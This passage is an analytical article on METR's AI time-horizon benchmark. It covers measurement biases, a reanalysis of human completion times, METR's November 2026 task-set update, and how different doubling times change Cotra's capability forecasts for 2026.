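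Failures on very easy tasks can inflate a model's estimated time horizon. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on the shortest tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted curve much shallower and raise the 50% horizon. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. No other model's horizon fell substantially. Older models have plenty of tasks on both sides of their horizons to constrain the curve.

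Errors in the human completion times also affect the newest models differently from earlier ones. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors in either direction mostly cancel out in the middle of the range, but not at the top, because tasks whose times are too high are overrepresented among those with the longest recorded times.

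To estimate the effect, METR added artificial errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a task set without errors. This adjustment lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. If the horizons of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were all too long by the same proportion, a leave-one-out test would not detect the error, but correcting it would lengthen the doubling time from 124 to 132 days since 2023 and from 101 to 111 days since 2024.

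ErnestScribbler examined the human times more broadly in a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in these times through to the doubling time and also considered failed attempts. METR's average ignores failed attempts, although they suggest that a task takes people longer than the successful times imply. Counting them raised horizons by 28–47%, and including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

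The formula shows why the doubling time still moved by less than 10%, since most of these changes shift all the horizons in the same direction. If counting failed attempts raised the oldest horizon since 2023 by 28% and the newest by 47%, with the percentage rising steadily in between, the difference would be 0.2 doublings over almost three years. That would shorten the doubling time from 124 to 121 days.

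The reanalysis gives a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times, which equals 1.2 doublings. At 124 days per doubling, an error of that size would move every forecast date based on the trend about five months earlier or later without changing the slope. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss made a similar point about a much larger adjustment. Allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty lowered the 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten but moved the forecasts by no more than about a year. However, Moss treated the human times as exactly known and warned that this made the intervals too narrow.

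The reanalysis could not test whether harder tasks had stronger experts, a bias that would make the newest horizons too short. If the experts on 12-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on four-minute tasks, for example, the rise from the November 2023 GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be 8.6 doublings instead of 7.6, and the doubling time would be about 109 days instead of 124. The overestimated lengths of the longest tasks would have the opposite effect and exaggerate the growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for the bias in expert skill.

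### METR's update of November 2026

METR released a new version of its plot on 20 November 2026, using a task set, TH2, that extends well beyond the range of TH1.1. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons still double about every 110 days.

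The size of this speedup depends on the earlier figure used for comparison. Both news reports describe the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, which would make the new pace only slightly faster, but the headline figure in March 2025 was seven months. A doubling time of 110 days is about 19% faster growth than the 131-day doubling time since 2023 on TH1.1.

METR's earlier horizons give a rough idea of which windows are consistent with the new figure. The next table adds GPT-6 Astra to the record-setting models up to Claude Mythos Preview, with Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours. For GPT-6 Astra, the table assumes a release in mid-September 2026 and a horizon of 40 hours, taking "a working week" to mean 40 hours.

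| First year in the window | Number of models | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 | 172 |
| 2023 | 16 | 119 |
| 2024 | 14 | 102 |
| 2025 | 9 | 111 |

A fit starting in 2019 would still give a doubling time of almost six months, so the 3.6-month figure almost certainly describes a more recent window. The three windows that start in 2023 or later all give doubling times within nine days of 110 days. With the 2026 releases included, the fast pace therefore depends less on the starting year than it did at the beginning of 2026, when the doubling time was 130 days for the fit from 2023 and 96 days for the fit from 2024.

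Adding very long tasks to the task set can also introduce errors that affect only recent models. Older models fail nearly all of these tasks, so the new tasks mainly affect the horizons of the newest models. If the new tasks are unusually easy for AI given their human times, or if those times are overestimated, the newest horizons will be too long and the line too steep. If the new tasks are unusually hard, the line will be too flat. If the three 2026 models in the table all had twice the horizon, the doubling time would fall from 119 to 110 days in the fit to models since 2023, and from 102 to 92 days in the fit since 2024. Halving their horizons instead would raise the doubling times to 130 and 115 days.

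The same tasks could also improve the fit, because they provide failures as well as successes for models near the top of TH1.1. Longer tasks could make it possible to estimate Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon rather than give only a lower limit. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended a month earlier that readers interpret time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks. These plots help show whether tasks that take humans longer are still harder for AI. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues has appendices on time horizon diagnostics and on how METR estimated task difficulty and human times.

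The 3.6-month doubling time is evidence only about tasks on which models already succeed often enough for a 50% horizon to be measured. The November results also include work on which models did poorly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America contrasts such work with the large gains in coding and mathematics. A model that fails every task of some kind has no measurable 50% horizon for it, so these tests can show a gap in ability but not how fast it is closing.

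### What the slope meant for a forecast

The choice between these doubling times matters for forecasts such as Cotra's for 2026. On 14 January, the longest published horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the 2019 to 2025 pace of a little less than two doublings a year, the longest horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because it was unclear whether recent growth was faster than the long-run trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours. The 20th percentile was around 15 hours and the 80th was around 40.

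Going from five hours in late November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 requires one doubling every 178 days. Reaching 40 hours, Cotra's 80th percentile, requires three doublings in 402 days, or one every 134 days. Two weeks after the forecast, METR reported a central estimate of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023. That is slightly faster than the pace Cotra had given only about a 20% chance of being exceeded.

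From the same starting point of five hours, METR's different doubling times lead to very different horizons at the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days | First version of the METR paper, since 2019 | 19 |
| 165 days | TH1, since 2023 | 27 |
| 131 days | TH1.1, since 2023 | 42 |
| 89 days | TH1.1, since 2024 | 115 |

By 5 March, with Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon estimated at about 12 hours, Cotra considered the January forecast much too low and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The revision also drew on other evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take people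 weeks or months.

Reaching 100 hours from 12 hours in the remaining 329 days requires a doubling every 108 days, close to the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November. If the forecast starts instead from the 7 hours 11 minutes measured on the private tasks, the same pace leads to only about 60 hours. Any error in the latest model's horizon carries over in full to a forecast that starts from it, even when that error hardly changes the slope.

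A forecast that extends the fitted line instead is less sensitive to the latest model, but more sensitive to the starting year. With Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, the line fitted to models since 2023 reaches 47 hours at the end of 2026, and the line fitted to models since 2024 reaches 99 hours. Lowering the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes reduces these forecasts to 41 and 79 hours. Including the two GPT-4 versions from 2023 therefore changes this forecast more than the disputed measurement of the newest model does.

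The best models in the November results had a horizon of about 40 hours, if "a working week" is taken literally. That is well above the median of Cotra's January forecast and equal to its 80th percentile, with more than a month of the year left. It is still far below 100 hours, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in mid-September would grow to about 79 hours by the end of December. Single horizons are typically uncertain by a factor of two, so 79 hours is too close to 100 to tell whether the March guess was too high. The comparison with Cotra's forecast is also imperfect because she was forecasting results on tasks like those in TH1.1, and the November tasks are longer and partly of a different kind.

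Cotra also doubts that human hours are a good measure of difficulty for tasks that take several weeks. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. Month-long software projects are easier to split up. If AI agents could divide such projects into tasks of about 80 hours and coordinate through written records, they might make progress on projects of almost any length. Their measured horizon would then rise sharply and steepen the line, even though their ability to do a single indivisible task had improved only a little. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because workers benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large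 team would need. By that measure, a project made of many parallel pieces would be much shorter than the time one person would need to complete it.
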